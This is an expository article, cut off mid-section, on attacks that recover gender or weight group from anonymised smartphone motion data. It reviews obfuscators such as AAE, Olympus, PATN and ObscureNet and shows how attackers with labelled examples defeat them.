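# Re-identification attacks on anonymised data: recovering private attributes with labelled examples

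## What the attacker holds, and how success is measured

A re-identification attack on anonymised data is an attempt to recover a private fact about a person from records altered to hide it. The usual example is a fitness tracker, which measures acceleration and rotation many times a second. An app uses the readings to work out whether the wearer is walking, jogging or climbing stairs, but a classifier can usually tell from the same readings whether the wearer is a man or a woman. A wearer who wants the activity log but not the gender inference can run a program that alters each stretch of motion data before the app receives it. *Anonymizing Sensor Data on the Edge* (Hajihassani, Ardakanian and Khazaei, 2020) uses this example to describe the threat, with the app's developer as the attacker. A data broker, an advertising agency or a government could also be the attacker.

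The program that alters the data is called an obfuscator. It should preserve the public attribute, here activity, and hide the private attribute, here gender. The utility of the altered data is the accuracy with which an app can still infer the public attribute from it. The obfuscator sends altered motion data rather than just the word "walking" because existing apps expect sensor readings as input. Hiding one attribute while preserving the other is difficult because the two share features. *Blinder* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2022) gives the example of slow movement, which is evidence of both a person's activity and their age group. Because of this overlap, called entanglement, an obfuscator that erases everything related to the private attribute will usually damage the public one.

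### Two kinds of attacker

Most evaluations of obfuscators assume a service provider that performs the promised service correctly but also uses an intrusive inference model, a classifier that predicts the private attribute from a record. For their own obfuscator, *PrivDiffuser*, Yang and Ardakanian (2024) assume that the provider may train this classifier on a public dataset of unaltered recordings, has no other information about the users, and does not know whether anyone altered the data. Such a provider is a fixed attacker, which applies the classifier to the data it receives without retraining it and accepts the predictions.

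A labelled attacker also holds obfuscated records with their private labels, which are the true values of the private attribute. The attacker can use these to learn how the obfuscator changes the data and adapt to those changes.

*CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025), which presents a later obfuscator, defends the assumption that the fixed attacker is unaware of the obfuscation, arguing that users may switch it on selectively or at random. This is plausible for a rarely used tool but much less so for a popular one, because the obfuscator has to run on the user's own device. *ObscureNet* (Hajihassnai, Ardakanian and Khazaei, 2021) describes a server that trains the networks and then sends their weights to every device, so anyone who buys such a device has a copy of the obfuscator.

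### Recovering an attribute or finding a name

In the literature on obfuscators, "re-identification" normally means recovering the hidden attribute. For example, the attacker learns that the wearer is a woman, but not who she is. Elsewhere in privacy research, the word means linking a record to a named person, as it does in *WristPrint* (Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues, 2021). The attacker in that paper has a motion recording from a known individual and a database of unnamed recordings, and tries to establish whether the individual is in the database and, if so, which entry is theirs. Among 353 people who wore a wrist device for ten weeks, the average risk of a correct match was 96% for someone who shared a full day of data.

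The WristPrint figure is for recordings released with little or no change to the signal, so it does not measure how well any obfuscator works. Recovering the private attribute is the same as naming the person when that attribute is the user's identity within a fixed group.

### How the attack runs

The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker obtains obfuscated records with their private labels.
2. The attacker fits a model that predicts the label from the obfuscated record.
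3. The attacker applies this model to the obfuscated records of everybody else.

Only the first step requires anything unusual, and the attacker can do it in two ways. One, which Hajihassani and colleagues describe, is to run unaltered labelled recordings through the obfuscator and keep the output. The attacker probably has the recordings already, since training the intrusive inference model required them. The attacker also needs access to the obfuscator, either as a working copy or as a service that accepts a record and returns the altered version. If the obfuscator makes random choices, the attacker can run the same recording through it many times and get a new training example each time.

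The attacker's copy needs to behave like the victim's. Blinder adapts on the device to each user's data, and PrivDiffuser lets users choose their own strength of protection. A model fitted to the output of the attacker's copy may therefore lose some accuracy on other people's records, though neither system was designed to keep one user's copy secret from other users.

The other way to get labelled examples is through a leak. Hajihassnai and colleagues simulate one in which the attacker gets 20% of the anonymised data and knows the true private attribute for that part. This attacker doesn't need access to the obfuscator, but does need something, such as an account name, device number or timestamp, that links an altered record to a person whose attribute is on file. A fitness app may well have such a link, because the altered data arrives under a user account and some users will have entered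 their gender when they signed up. Assuming that the provider has no information about its users excludes this case, so results that depend on that assumption call for caution.

An attacker can label many records with little effort, because gender and weight group describe a person rather than a single record. One entry in a user profile labels every record that user releases. But a model trained on thousands of records from only three people may learn their individual gaits instead of anything general about gender.

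### Three uses for the old model

An attacker with labelled examples usually starts with an intrusive inference model trained on unaltered data, and can use it in several ways, some of which require more resources than others.

The attacker can use labelled obfuscated records to correct the old model's answers. The attacker runs the model on these records, counts how often each answer occurs with each true value, and from then on replaces each answer with the true value that most often accompanied it. For a two-valued attribute there are only four counts, and the decision is often just whether to keep the answers or swap them. A few dozen labels can be enough to decide this, provided they come from several people and the pattern is strong. The attacker does not need to see inside the model. The method fails if the model's answers no longer vary with the private attribute, even when the records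 still contain evidence that the model overlooks.

In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker continues training the model on the labelled obfuscated records. This requires the model's weights and more labels than a simple correction does. But the attack can recover evidence after the obfuscator has moved or rescaled it within the signal, because the model can change which features it uses.

**Training from scratch.** The attacker keeps only the architecture (the arrangement of layers) and trains a new model on obfuscated records alone. This takes the most labels because no weights carry over, but the new model also has no patterns learned from unaltered data. Hajihassani and colleagues gave their attacker the same architecture as their gender classifier. Yang and Ardakanian did the same when they attacked CLOAK, and also kept the training settings.

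All three uses need the labelled records, which an attacker can get only with the obfuscator or a key. An attacker with neither is a fixed attacker, however good the model is.

### MotionSense and MobiAct

The experiments on ObscureNet, PrivDiffuser and CLOAK share two public datasets of smartphone motion data.

MotionSense contains recordings of 24 people, 14 men and 10 women, who carried an iPhone 6s in a pocket and performed six activities over 15 trials. The experiments treat gender as the private attribute and use only walking, jogging, going upstairs and going downstairs. Sitting and standing produce nearly the same sensor readings, and Hajihassani and colleagues found that even the two combined gave too little data to infer gender. The experiments train on nine trials and test on the other six, so the same people appear in both sets.

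MobiAct is larger, with 66 people, 12 everyday activities and four kinds of fall. The earlier experiments use 37 of the people, 20 men and 17 women, to roughly balance the sexes; those on PrivDiffuser and CLOAK use 36. The activities used are walking, standing, jogging and going upstairs. The private attributes are gender and weight group (up to 70 kg, 70 to 90 kg, and above 90 kg). About 80% of the data is used for training and the rest for testing.

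In both datasets, a record is a window of 128 consecutive samples, and each window starts 10 samples after the previous one starts. MotionSense has 50 samples a second, so a window covers 2.56 seconds and a new one begins every fifth of a second. MobiAct has 20 samples a second, so a window covers 6.4 seconds.

The private attributes are easy to infer from unaltered windows. Hajihassnai and colleagues trained classifiers that recognised gender with 93% accuracy in MotionSense and 98% in MobiAct, and weight group with 92%.

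Uneven activity counts and overlapping windows affect every result obtained with this set-up. In MobiAct, walking and standing make up about 94% of the test windows in the ObscureNet experiments and going upstairs only about 1%, so overall accuracy depends very little on the results for stairs. Neighbouring windows share 118 of their 128 samples, and a window in the middle of a recording overlaps with 24 others. If a leak exposes a random fifth of all windows, the chance that it includes none of those 24 is about 0.5%, so nearly every window under attack has a labelled neighbour covering part of the same movement by the same person. This is a fair model of a leak that exposes scattered pieces of everyone's data, but a poor model of step three above, in which the attacker moves on to people about whom they know nothing. Accuracy there could be lower.

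### The best possible attacker

Every accuracy in this literature belongs to some particular classifier, whereas the user of an obfuscator wants to know what the released data gives away to anyone. Probability theory provides a definition of that quantity. Write x′ for a released record, s for a possible value of the private attribute, and P(s | x′) for the probability that s is the true value given the record. Then:

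accuracy of the best possible attacker = average over x′ of [ max over s of P(s | x′) ]

For each record, the best attacker guesses the most probable value of the private attribute given that record, and the chance that the guess is right equals that value's probability. The attacker's overall success rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each record occurs.

Suppose half of all released records show pattern A, and 80% of these come from women. The other half show pattern B, and 30% of these come from women. The best attacker answers "woman" for A and "man" for B, and is right 80% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second, or 75% overall. Someone who ignored the records and always answered "woman" would be right 55% of the time.

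*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) describes attribute inference in similar formal terms, as a search for the sensitive value with the highest posterior probability, but the attacker there queries a trained model instead of reading an altered record.

No classifier can exceed this figure. For a given x′, a classifier names one value, and the probability that it is correct is at most the probability of the most likely value. This holds for each record, so it also holds for the average. Apart from sampling error, the accuracy of any tested classifier is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. High accuracy proves a leak, but low accuracy may mean either that the obfuscator works or that the classifier had the wrong architecture, too few labels or poor training.

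In tests of CLOAK on MotionSense, the measured privacy depended on which network the attacker used. Yang and Ardakanian trained a convolutional network, a standard type of classifier for signals, on labelled obfuscated windows and recovered gender with 54% accuracy. A Transformer, a more powerful type of network, reached 57%, although the release was no less private than before. An attacker can also simply guess the most common value every time. Of the 24 people in MotionSense, 14 are men, so if everyone contributes about the same number of windows, always answering "man" is right 58% of the time, more often than either network. Both results are encouraging for CLOAK, but they are almost certainly not the best an attacker could do.

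The formula also depends on what counts as one record. Gender does not change between windows, so an attacker can collect many windows from one person and take a majority vote of the classifier's guesses. If each guess were right with probability 54%, independently of the others, the vote would be right about 79% of the time over 101 windows and more than 99% of the time over 1,001. In MotionSense, 1,001 windows without overlap come to 43 minutes of movement. Real errors are not independent, because a classifier that gets a man's gender wrong once because of his gait will probably get it wrong again, so the true gain must be smaller. But pooling works in the related task of matching recordings to people, where Saleheen and colleagues combine the classifier's outputs over many short segments. Per-window accuracy slightly above chance therefore does not by itself show that someone who wears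 a tracker all day is safe.

Only a proof could establish a limit on how well the best attacker can do. Some methods of releasing tables have such formal guarantees, but Yang and Ardakanian acknowledge that PrivDiffuser has only empirical support.

### Privacy loss

The usual summary figure compares an attacker's accuracy with the chance level, the accuracy of guessing without looking at the record. Yang and Ardakanian define it in the CLOAK experiments as

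privacy loss = | accuracy − 1 / number of possible values |

and express it in percentage points. An attacker who recovers gender with 54% accuracy causes a privacy loss of 4 points. For the three weight groups the chance level is 33.3%, so an accuracy of 43.3% means a loss of 10 points. Earlier papers, including the one on PrivDiffuser, often use "privacy loss" for the accuracy itself, and their figures need converting before any comparison.

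The formula uses an absolute value because accuracy well below chance also reveals the private attribute. If a classifier recognises gender in altered records only 10% of the time, an attacker who swaps its answers is right 90% of the time. Accuracies of 10% and 90% are both 40 points from the 50% expected of random guessing, so both give a privacy loss of 40 points. This pattern appears when an obfuscator changes the private attribute by a fixed rule, for instance by always making men's data look like women's.

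Researchers have not always treated low accuracy this way. Hajihassnai and colleagues compare the fixed-rule version of ObscureNet with competing methods by how close each brings the attacker's accuracy to zero, arguing that random changes can later raise it to chance. Yang and Ardakanian want accuracy near chance from the start, because an attacker can learn a nearly fixed mapping and undo it. They also criticise the evaluation of MaSS, another obfuscator, for treating every result below chance as equal to chance.

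When an attribute has more than two values, the formula can understate the leak. For example, a classifier that is always wrong about which of the three weight groups a person belongs to has a privacy loss of 33.3 points. But each wrong answer rules out one group, and a guess between the other two is right half the time if they are equally likely. If the obfuscator always moves people from one group to the next in a fixed order, the attacker can learn that order from a few labels and recover everyone's weight group.

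A privacy loss of zero can also be misread, especially when it is measured with a fixed attacker. For example, an obfuscator might alter motion data so that the old classifier answers "woman" for everybody. With equal numbers of men and women, the classifier is right half the time and the measured loss is zero. But the altered records of men and women may still differ in ways the old classifier never learned to use, and a model trained on labelled examples could separate them completely.

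## Autoencoders trained to fool a chosen classifier

One common way to build an obfuscator is to train it against a particular classifier and stop when that classifier fails. The resulting obfuscator is likely to fool an old classifier while leaving evidence of the private attributes in the data.

The method, adversarial training, uses two neural networks. The obfuscator alters each record, and the training opponent predicts the private attribute from the altered version. Training alternates between adjusting the opponent to improve its predictions and adjusting the obfuscator to make them worse, until the opponent does no better than chance. Training also penalises lost utility, because otherwise the obfuscator could defeat the opponent by releasing the same blank record every time.

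Raval, Machanavajjhala and Pan (2019), in *Olympus*, write this as a minimax objective. With G for the obfuscator and A for an attacker, it is

min over G of [ λ · U(G) + (1 − λ) · max over A of P(G, A) ]

U(G) is the error of the app's classifier on altered records. P(G, A) measures how far A's predictions are from giving every value of the private attribute the same probability, so it is large when A is confident. The inner "max" selects the most damaging attacker for a given obfuscator, and the outer "min" selects the obfuscator that does best against its worst attacker. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between utility and privacy. A constant output is a perfect solution at λ = 0, as is returning the data unchanged at λ = 1.

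If training searched all possible attackers, success would limit what even the best attacker could learn. In practice, A can only be a network with one fixed structure, and the autoencoder is trained against a single such network that improves a little at each step.

### The Anonymizing Autoencoder

*Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization* (Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues, 2018) introduces the Anonymizing Autoencoder (AAE), a network trained adversarially to hide which of the 24 people in MotionSense produced a window of motion data. Its encoder compresses the window into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder expands the list into a new window of the original size, which the app receives.

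Three classifiers guide the training. One tries to identify the user from the compressed list, and another tries to do so from the finished window. The third tries to recognise the activity from the finished window. Training changes the autoencoder's weights to reduce

L = βi · Li − βa · La + βd · Ld

where the three β values set the importance of each term. La is the logarithm of the probability that the activity classifier gives to the correct activity, so subtracting it rewards windows in which the activity is still recognisable. Ld is the mean squared difference between the original window and the altered one. Li, the identity loss, is the term that hides the user. For one window it is

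Li = −log(1 − p_true) − log(1 − p_max)

where p_true is the probability that the identity classifier gives to the real user, and p_max is the highest probability it gives to anyone. The first part falls as the classifier becomes less inclined to name the real user. On its own it would reward an autoencoder that always turned one user's data into another's, which an attacker could easily reverse. The second part therefore penalises any confident answer, right or wrong.

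For 24 users, this loss is lowest when the classifier assigns zero probability to the real user and equal probability to each of the other 23. For a two-valued attribute such as gender, where ruling out one value confirms the other, the loss is lowest when both values get 50%.

Each round of training fits the three classifiers to the autoencoder's current output, freezes them, and then trains the autoencoder against them. After training, a classifier trained on unaltered recordings identified the right user in 6.98% of altered windows, compared with 96.20% of unaltered ones and about 4% by chance. With an older method that hides identity only in the compressed list, the same classifier identified the right user in 15.92% of windows, which supports checking the finished window as well. Activity recognition was as good as before.

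Malekzadeh and colleagues trained an activity classifier on AAE's output before measuring utility, but they measured privacy with an identity classifier that had not been trained on that output. Another of the paper's experiments indicates how much this can matter. When they reduced the recordings to five samples a second, the classifier trained on unaltered data identified only 13.53% of windows correctly, while a network trained on the reduced recordings distinguished the 24 users with over 60% accuracy. The paper does not report the accuracy of an identity classifier trained on AAE's output.

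### Olympus

Raval and colleagues tested their own obfuscator, also called Olympus, much more severely. They assumed an attacker with labelled examples and full access to the obfuscator. Olympus also keeps the target app's own classifier fixed during training, so the app can use the altered data without being modified.

The attackers in the objective are all neural networks of a given structure, with any possible weights. To test the obfuscation against attackers outside this group as well, Raval and colleagues trained five kinds of attacker on the obfuscated data: a network with the same structure as the training opponent, a network with one more layer, logistic regression, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a boundary. The table gives the privacy loss for each in percentage points.

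| Dataset | Private attribute | Same structure | Extra layer | Logistic regression | Random forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH (images of actions) | identity, 6 people | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| StateFarm (images of drivers) | identity, 10 people | 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| CIFAR10 (objects, with faces added) | face, 2 classes | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| HAR (motion sensors) | identity, 30 people | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
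| OPPORTUNITY (motion sensors) | identity, 4 people | 11 | 13 | 16 | 43 | 17 |

Olympus did well against neural networks on four of the five datasets. Simpler models, which it had not been trained against, usually recovered more. On OPPORTUNITY, a forest of only ten trees identified the right person 68% of the time, compared with 36% for the network with the opponent's structure. On HAR, where the chance level is 3.3% because there are 30 people, the forest's nine points meant it was right about three times as often as the network. Standard errors of up to nine points make the HAR comparison uncertain, but they are too small to explain the result on OPPORTUNITY.

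Raval and colleagues attribute the general pattern to using neural networks as training opponents, and the OPPORTUNITY result to the many different sensors in that dataset. A further explanation for the image datasets is that the three simpler models received features designed for detecting people instead of raw pixels. Hajihassani and colleagues consider Olympus a significant improvement on other adversarially trained obfuscators, but say it defends poorly against attackers that use random forests.

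Some of the protection did not depend on adversarial training. On KTH, privacy stayed high even with λ set to 1, which removes the privacy term from the objective. The obfuscator kept only the information needed to recognise actions, which happened to reveal little about who was performing them. A low privacy loss on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training can separate two attributes that share many features.

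### Why a new attacker can succeed

During training, an obfuscator gets information about its leaks only from the opponent. Suppose the opponent distinguishes men from women by the height of the peaks in the acceleration signal. The obfuscator can reduce its loss by evening out the peaks, and the privacy term does not penalise it for leaving a faint ripple whose rhythm differs between men and women. The opponent may detect the ripple in the next round, but the obfuscator can then move the evidence to another feature of the signal. When training stops, the opponent has had only a limited time to train against the latest version. A new attacker can train for as long as necessary against an obfuscator that no longer changes.

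Malekzadeh and colleagues found that AAE's output contains periodic components absent from the original signal, and they expected these to make users harder to re-identify. That holds only if the new components do not depend on the user. Training checks for this dependence with only one type of classifier, so another type might still re-identify users.

The theory behind AAE has the same gap. Malekzadeh and colleagues begin with mutual information, written I(s; x′), which measures how much the released record x′ reveals about the private attribute s. For any function f that an attacker applies to the record,

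I(s; x′) ≥ I(s; f(x′))

Processing a record cannot add information about the person, so if the left side is close to zero, every attacker fails. But the left side is too hard to calculate for a whole window of sensor readings, so training uses a classifier's error instead. A classifier is only one choice of f, and the left side can still be large when the right side is zero for that f.

The alteration also does not have to destroy any evidence. AAE applies a fixed function, so the same window always produces the same output. If no two windows produced the same output, an attacker could in principle reverse the function and recover all the original evidence. Compression prevents a perfect reversal, but the activity and distortion terms both push the autoencoder to keep the output informative.

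### Labelled attacks on AAE

Hajihassani and colleagues trained an attacker on AAE's output for MotionSense, with the true gender known for a fifth of the data. It recovered gender with 93.7% accuracy, averaged over 20 runs. Their ordinary gender classifier scored 93.35% on unaltered recordings, so AAE gave effectively no protection against this attacker.

A year later, Hajihassnai and colleagues ran a similar attack on both motion datasets. They also tested the fixed attacker, so the effect of retraining is easy to see.

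| Private attribute | Unaltered data | AAE, fixed attacker | AAE, labelled attacker | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, MotionSense | 93.35% | 53.15% | 88.3% | 50% |
| Gender, MobiAct | 97.61% | 50.49% | 93.72% | 50% |
| Weight group, MobiAct | 91.53% | 57.66% | 89.63% | 33.3% |

AAE looks almost perfect at hiding gender from the fixed attacker, with a privacy loss of about 3 points on MotionSense and less than 1 on MobiAct. When the attacker has labelled examples, the losses are 38 and 44 points. For weight group, the fixed attacker was still right 57.66% of the time, so AAE had not fooled even the kind of attacker its designers had tested it against. Retraining brought the attacker's accuracy to within two points of the figure for unaltered data.

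The near-chance results for gender also seem to come partly from a classifier that gave the same answer for most windows, whoever was wearing the phone. On MotionSense, its F1 score (a measure that drops when a classifier rarely predicts one of the classes) was 42.83%, ten points below its accuracy. On unaltered data, the two figures were almost equal.

The two studies' results on MotionSense differ by more than five points. They used different gender classifiers, a fully connected network in 2020 and a convolutional one in 2021, and AAE may also have turned out differently when retrained. Neither paper discusses the gap, but it matters little for the conclusion because even the lower figure is far above chance.

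A more serious reservation is that the developers of competing obfuscators ran all of these tests. The two teams have three researchers in common, and both papers use AAE as a baseline for their new method. AAE was designed to hide identity, but both teams used it to hide gender or weight group. Hajihassnai and colleagues ran the code from Malekzadeh's group on both datasets, whereas the 2020 team used its own implementation for MobiAct. Neither paper reports a search for the β weights that would best resist a labelled attacker. Stronger weights on the identity term might have lowered the attacker's accuracy, but would probably also have reduced activity recognition, which was still at 93% on MotionSense and 98% on MobiAct.

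However, the attack worked just as well against the rivals' own obfuscators when these changed the private attribute by a fixed rule, so the rivals do not appear to have chosen the test to make only AAE look bad. The effect is also so large that poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of it. The experiments do not show how well the attack would work on people who supplied no labelled windows, since the labelled windows in the 2021 study came from the same people as the windows under attack.

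### The same failure in text

Language researchers had already found that a new attacker could succeed where the opponent used in training had failed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied networks that classify tweets. Such a network converts a tweet into a list of numbers, its representation, and bases its decision on that list. The aim was to remove the author's race, gender or age from the representation, so that the decision could not depend on it. As in AAE, an obfuscator is trained against an opponent, but here the obfuscator is the part of the network that produces the representation, and no altered tweet is released.

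Elazar and Goldberg trained the networks on two tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. They used about 160,000 tweets for each dataset and balanced the data so that guessing would give 50% accuracy for every attribute. They used a tweet's dialect as a proxy for race. During training, the opponent's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, which would normally count as success.

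They then froze the network and trained a new attacker on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture, training data and test data as the opponent. For race in the sentiment task, the opponent scored 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while the new attacker reached 56.0%. Across the four combinations of task and attribute they tested, new attackers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%. The new attackers' only advantage over the opponent was that they trained on representations that had stopped changing.

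In the mention task, adversarial training reduced an attacker's accuracy at recovering race from 71.5% to 63.1%. Accuracy for gender fell only from 60.1% to 58.5%, so most of the gender leak remained. Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the opponent by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units while the attacker kept 300, increasing its weight in the training objective, and using several opponents at once. These changes helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. When the opponent's weight exceeded five times the default, the network could no longer learn its main task.

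Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, repeated the mention experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They found that the attacker generalised poorly to new tweets, both from the same source and from other domains, and concluded that it had relied on correlations peculiar to the original sample. An attacker trained on the undefended network did not generalise either. Part of the apparent leak of gender or age may therefore have been specific to that collection of tweets. Elazar and Goldberg had checked one attacker on unseen data, where accuracy rose to 59.7%, but only for race in the sentiment task.

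The correction weakens the claim that these networks encode gender or age in a general way. It does much less to defend adversarial training, because the opponent had access to the same correlations and failed to exploit them. An attacker whose targets all belong to the sample can also use such correlations. For AAE, the corresponding check would be to train the attacker on some people and test it on others.

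*BLIND* (2022), which proposes a way to reduce bias in language models without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was highly unstable on its tasks and that later techniques by Ravfogel and colleagues handle attribute leakage better. In medical imaging, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) includes a small exploratory test on chest X-rays with several opponents at once. A demographic attribute could be recovered with a score of 0.961 without any defence and 0.521 to 0.771 with it, depending on the setting, where 0.5 is chance. The strongest setting came close to removing the attribute, with a modest loss of diagnostic performance, but the test used only one training run per setting.

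### Small perturbations in real time

In *Privacy on the Fly* (November 2025), Song, Lin and colleagues propose a lighter alteration for motion data. They object that autoencoders and similar obfuscators need a complete window of data before they can release anything, and that rebuilding the whole signal can spoil it for uses such as counting steps. Their Predictive Adversarial Transformation Network (PATN) uses recent sensor data to predict a small perturbation for upcoming readings, which the phone adds to each reading as soon as it arrives.

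PATN limits the perturbation in each sensor dimension to at most 5% of the standard deviation, and no more than the natural variation that Song and colleagues measured when people used phones fixed to a table. It therefore has to find the small changes that affect a classifier most, which it does by training with access to the internals of existing gender or age classifiers. If the classifier labels a window "man", PATN adds a perturbation that pushes the label towards "woman". Another term in the loss keeps the perturbation effective when the attacker's window starts at a different moment from PATN's.

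Song and colleagues report the equal error rate, which is the error of a classifier adjusted to make both kinds of mistake equally often. Guessing gives 50%. PATN raised this rate from 8.30% to 41.65% for gender in MotionSense, and from 7.56% to 46.22% for telling children from adults in ChildShield. ChildShield is a dataset of 1,875 people playing games on phones. A step counter found 7,916 steps in the original data and 7,937 in the perturbed data.

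The evaluation also covers classifiers that were not used to train PATN. Three new architectures had equal error rates of 36.76% to 38.79% on perturbed data, compared with 4.97% to 11.78% on unaltered data. This is useful evidence that PATN can protect against a provider who uses a different model, but it does not show whether PATN protects against one who uses different training data. None of the paper's experiments used an attacker trained on perturbed recordings, so all the reported protection is against fixed attackers, as in the original evaluation of AAE.

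An attacker with labelled examples would probably do much better. PATN trains against fixed classifiers, whereas AAE retrains its opposing classifiers as the obfuscator changes. PATN's perturbation is also so small that nearly all the original signal remains, including whatever distinguished men from women. The perturbation may even add evidence, since PATN has to push men's and women's data in opposite directions, and a new classifier could learn to recognise the direction. An attacker could easily get labelled examples, because Song and colleagues have published the code and MotionSense includes gender labels.

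## Changing the private attribute by rule or at random: latent shifts and ObscureNet

An obfuscator can replace the private attribute instead of erasing it, for example by turning a woman's walking data into data that resembles a man's. An app can still recognise the walking, while a gender classifier trained on unaltered data gives the wrong answer. The protection depends mainly on how the obfuscator chooses the new value. If it always swaps the two genders, an attacker with a few labelled examples can swap them back. Choosing at random for each window makes the attack much harder, although attackers in the published experiments still did better than chance.

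Omid Hajihassani and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2020. A year later, Hajihassani (spelled Hajihassnai) and colleagues introduced ObscureNet. Both methods use a variational autoencoder. The 2020 method edits the autoencoder's compressed code, whereas ObscureNet leaves the code unchanged and changes the private attribute that the decoder receives with it.

### Variational autoencoders

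An ordinary autoencoder turns each window of motion data into one fixed list of numbers, its code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns the window into a range of possible codes. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program then draws the actual value:

z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The decoder rebuilds the window from z. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

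reconstruction error + β · KL

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal one. For a single number in the code it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. This term keeps the codes of different windows close together, so that a point near several known codes usually decodes to plausible movement. Otherwise, an edited code might decode to a signal that no activity classifier could recognise. A larger β tends to make each number in the code represent a separate feature of the movement, but makes the rebuilt window less accurate.

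Because of ε, the same window produces a slightly different output each time, even in the versions of their methods that both papers call "deterministic". The word refers only to how the obfuscator changes the private attribute.

### Shifting the code

The 2020 method processes each window in four steps.

1. Two classifiers trained on unaltered data infer the activity and the gender.
2. The encoder for that activity produces a code.
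3. The obfuscator subtracts the average code for that activity and gender, and adds the average code for the same activity and the other gender.
4. The decoder for that activity turns the new code into a window of motion data.

If z̄ stands for an average code, the third step is

new code = z − z̄(activity, inferred gender) + z̄(activity, other gender)

Suppose that each code has two numbers and that a woman's walking window has the code (1.2, −0.3). If the average code is (1.0, 0.5) for women walking and (−0.8, 0.7) for men walking, the window's code differs from the women's average by (0.2, −0.8). Adding this difference to the men's average gives the new code, (−0.6, −0.1).

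The shift works well only if the difference between the two averages captures most of what distinguishes men from women. Hajihassani and colleagues therefore added a small classifier that predicts gender from the code, and trained the encoder to make its task easier. The extra term in the training loss is

− α · log(probability that the classifier gives to the true gender)

The term pushes men's and women's codes apart so that a single shift can move a code from one group to the other. Adversarial training would do the opposite, making the gender harder to predict. Hajihassani and colleagues expected the obfuscator to protect against a wider range of attackers because it is not trained to fool any particular classifier.

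They also trained a separate VAE for each activity, which reduced the total number of weights from about 24 million to 2 million. A fixed attacker reached 17.84% accuracy on MotionSense against this version, compared with 39.62% against an earlier version with a single VAE and no gender classifier. They credit the separate VAEs for this improvement, but the extra term in the loss was probably more important. *Learning Representations for Anonymizing Sensor Data in IoT Applications* (Hajihassani, 2021), a master's thesis that covers both methods, reports that the fixed attacker reached 63.94% against separate VAEs trained without the term.

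Utility remained high. Activity recognition on MotionSense fell from 96.93% to 96.04%, and most of the loss came from walking downstairs.

### Reversing the shift

The fixed attacker's accuracy fell from 93.35% on unaltered windows to 17.84% on shifted ones. But an attacker who swaps every answer gets 82.16% right without retraining, which is still a privacy loss of 32 points.

The attacker must know that the answers are reversed, but a handful of labels is enough to find out. Suppose the attacker has ten obfuscated windows with known genders and that the classifier's errors on them are independent. Wrong answers will outnumber right ones with a probability of about 98%. The probability of a tie is 1.7%, and right answers will outnumber wrong ones less than once in 200 attempts. The ten windows should come from ten different people, because ten windows from one man with an unusual gait could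 all be misleading in the same way.

The obfuscator keeps the activity recognisable, so the attacker can also concentrate on the most revealing activities. Swapping the answers gives 84.66% for walking but only 73.75% for walking downstairs on MotionSense, and 89.47% for walking on MobiAct.

Swapping cannot recover everything because the shift did not always change the classifier's prediction. The evaluation used the same gender classifier for the fixed attacker and step one of the obfuscator. When the classifier misclassifies a man's window as a woman's, the obfuscator shifts it further towards the men's codes, and the classifier may then predict correctly. If the shift changed correct and incorrect predictions equally often, it must have changed about 87% of them to produce the measured accuracy. For the other 13% of windows, swapping replaces the original prediction with its opposite.

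An attacker who retrains the classifier does not have this limitation. Hajihassani and colleagues gave their attacker a random 20% of the training set in obfuscated form, labelled with the true genders. The retrained model recovered gender with 98.8% accuracy on average over 20 runs.

This is higher than the 93.35% for unaltered data, so the obfuscator seems to have made gender easier to recognise. One likely reason is that the training term had separated the codes by gender, and the shift swapped the two groups but kept them separate. The obfuscator also runs its own gender classifier before every shift, and because the shift follows a consistent rule, the output reveals the classifier's prediction. The higher figure may instead come from testing on training data. The labels came from the training set, and the paper does not specify whether the targets came from the remaining training windows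 or from the separate test trials. The obfuscator's classifier would probably have been right more than 93.35% of the time on training windows.

The same weakness is harder to spot when the private attribute has more than two values. For the three weight groups in MobiAct, the deterministic rule moved the lightest group to the middle one, the middle to the heaviest and the heaviest to the lightest. The fixed attacker was right 30.37% of the time, close to the chance level of 33.3%. The rule is easy to reverse, yet it would seem to give almost perfect privacy if judged by that figure alone.

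### A coin flip for each window

To prevent the attacker from learning the rule, Hajihassani and colleagues also tested a probabilistic version, which shifts each window with a probability of one half and otherwise leaves its code unchanged. The random numbers come from a cryptographically secure generator, so an attacker cannot predict which windows the obfuscator will shift. The retrained attacker's accuracy on MotionSense fell from 98.8% to 77.2%.

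That is a large improvement, but 77.2% is still 27 points above chance and 19 points above always answering "man", which would be right about 58% of the time on this dataset.

A coin flip has a much greater effect on the fixed attacker. If half the windows are shifted and half are not, that attacker's accuracy should be close to the average of 93.35% and 17.84%, which is 55.6%. This score is low mainly because it mixes right and wrong answers in equal parts. The output can still contain evidence about gender, so the score is a poor guide to how well a labelled attacker would do.

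### How ObscureNet separates the attribute from the code

The 2020 method depends on average codes that a central server must calculate and send to every device. ObscureNet needs no averages because its decoder takes the private attribute as a separate input. During training, the decoder rebuilds the original window from the code and the person's true gender. After training, the obfuscator can supply a different gender with the same code. Hajihassnai and colleagues again used a separate encoder and decoder for each activity.

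A decoder built this way can still fail to use its gender input. The encoder processes the whole window, so the code may already contain enough evidence of gender for the decoder to rebuild the signal, and changing the separate input would then have little effect. This happened on MotionSense when the researchers tested the design without further protection. They gave the decoder the wrong gender every time, but the fixed attacker still identified the true gender for 61.60% of windows.

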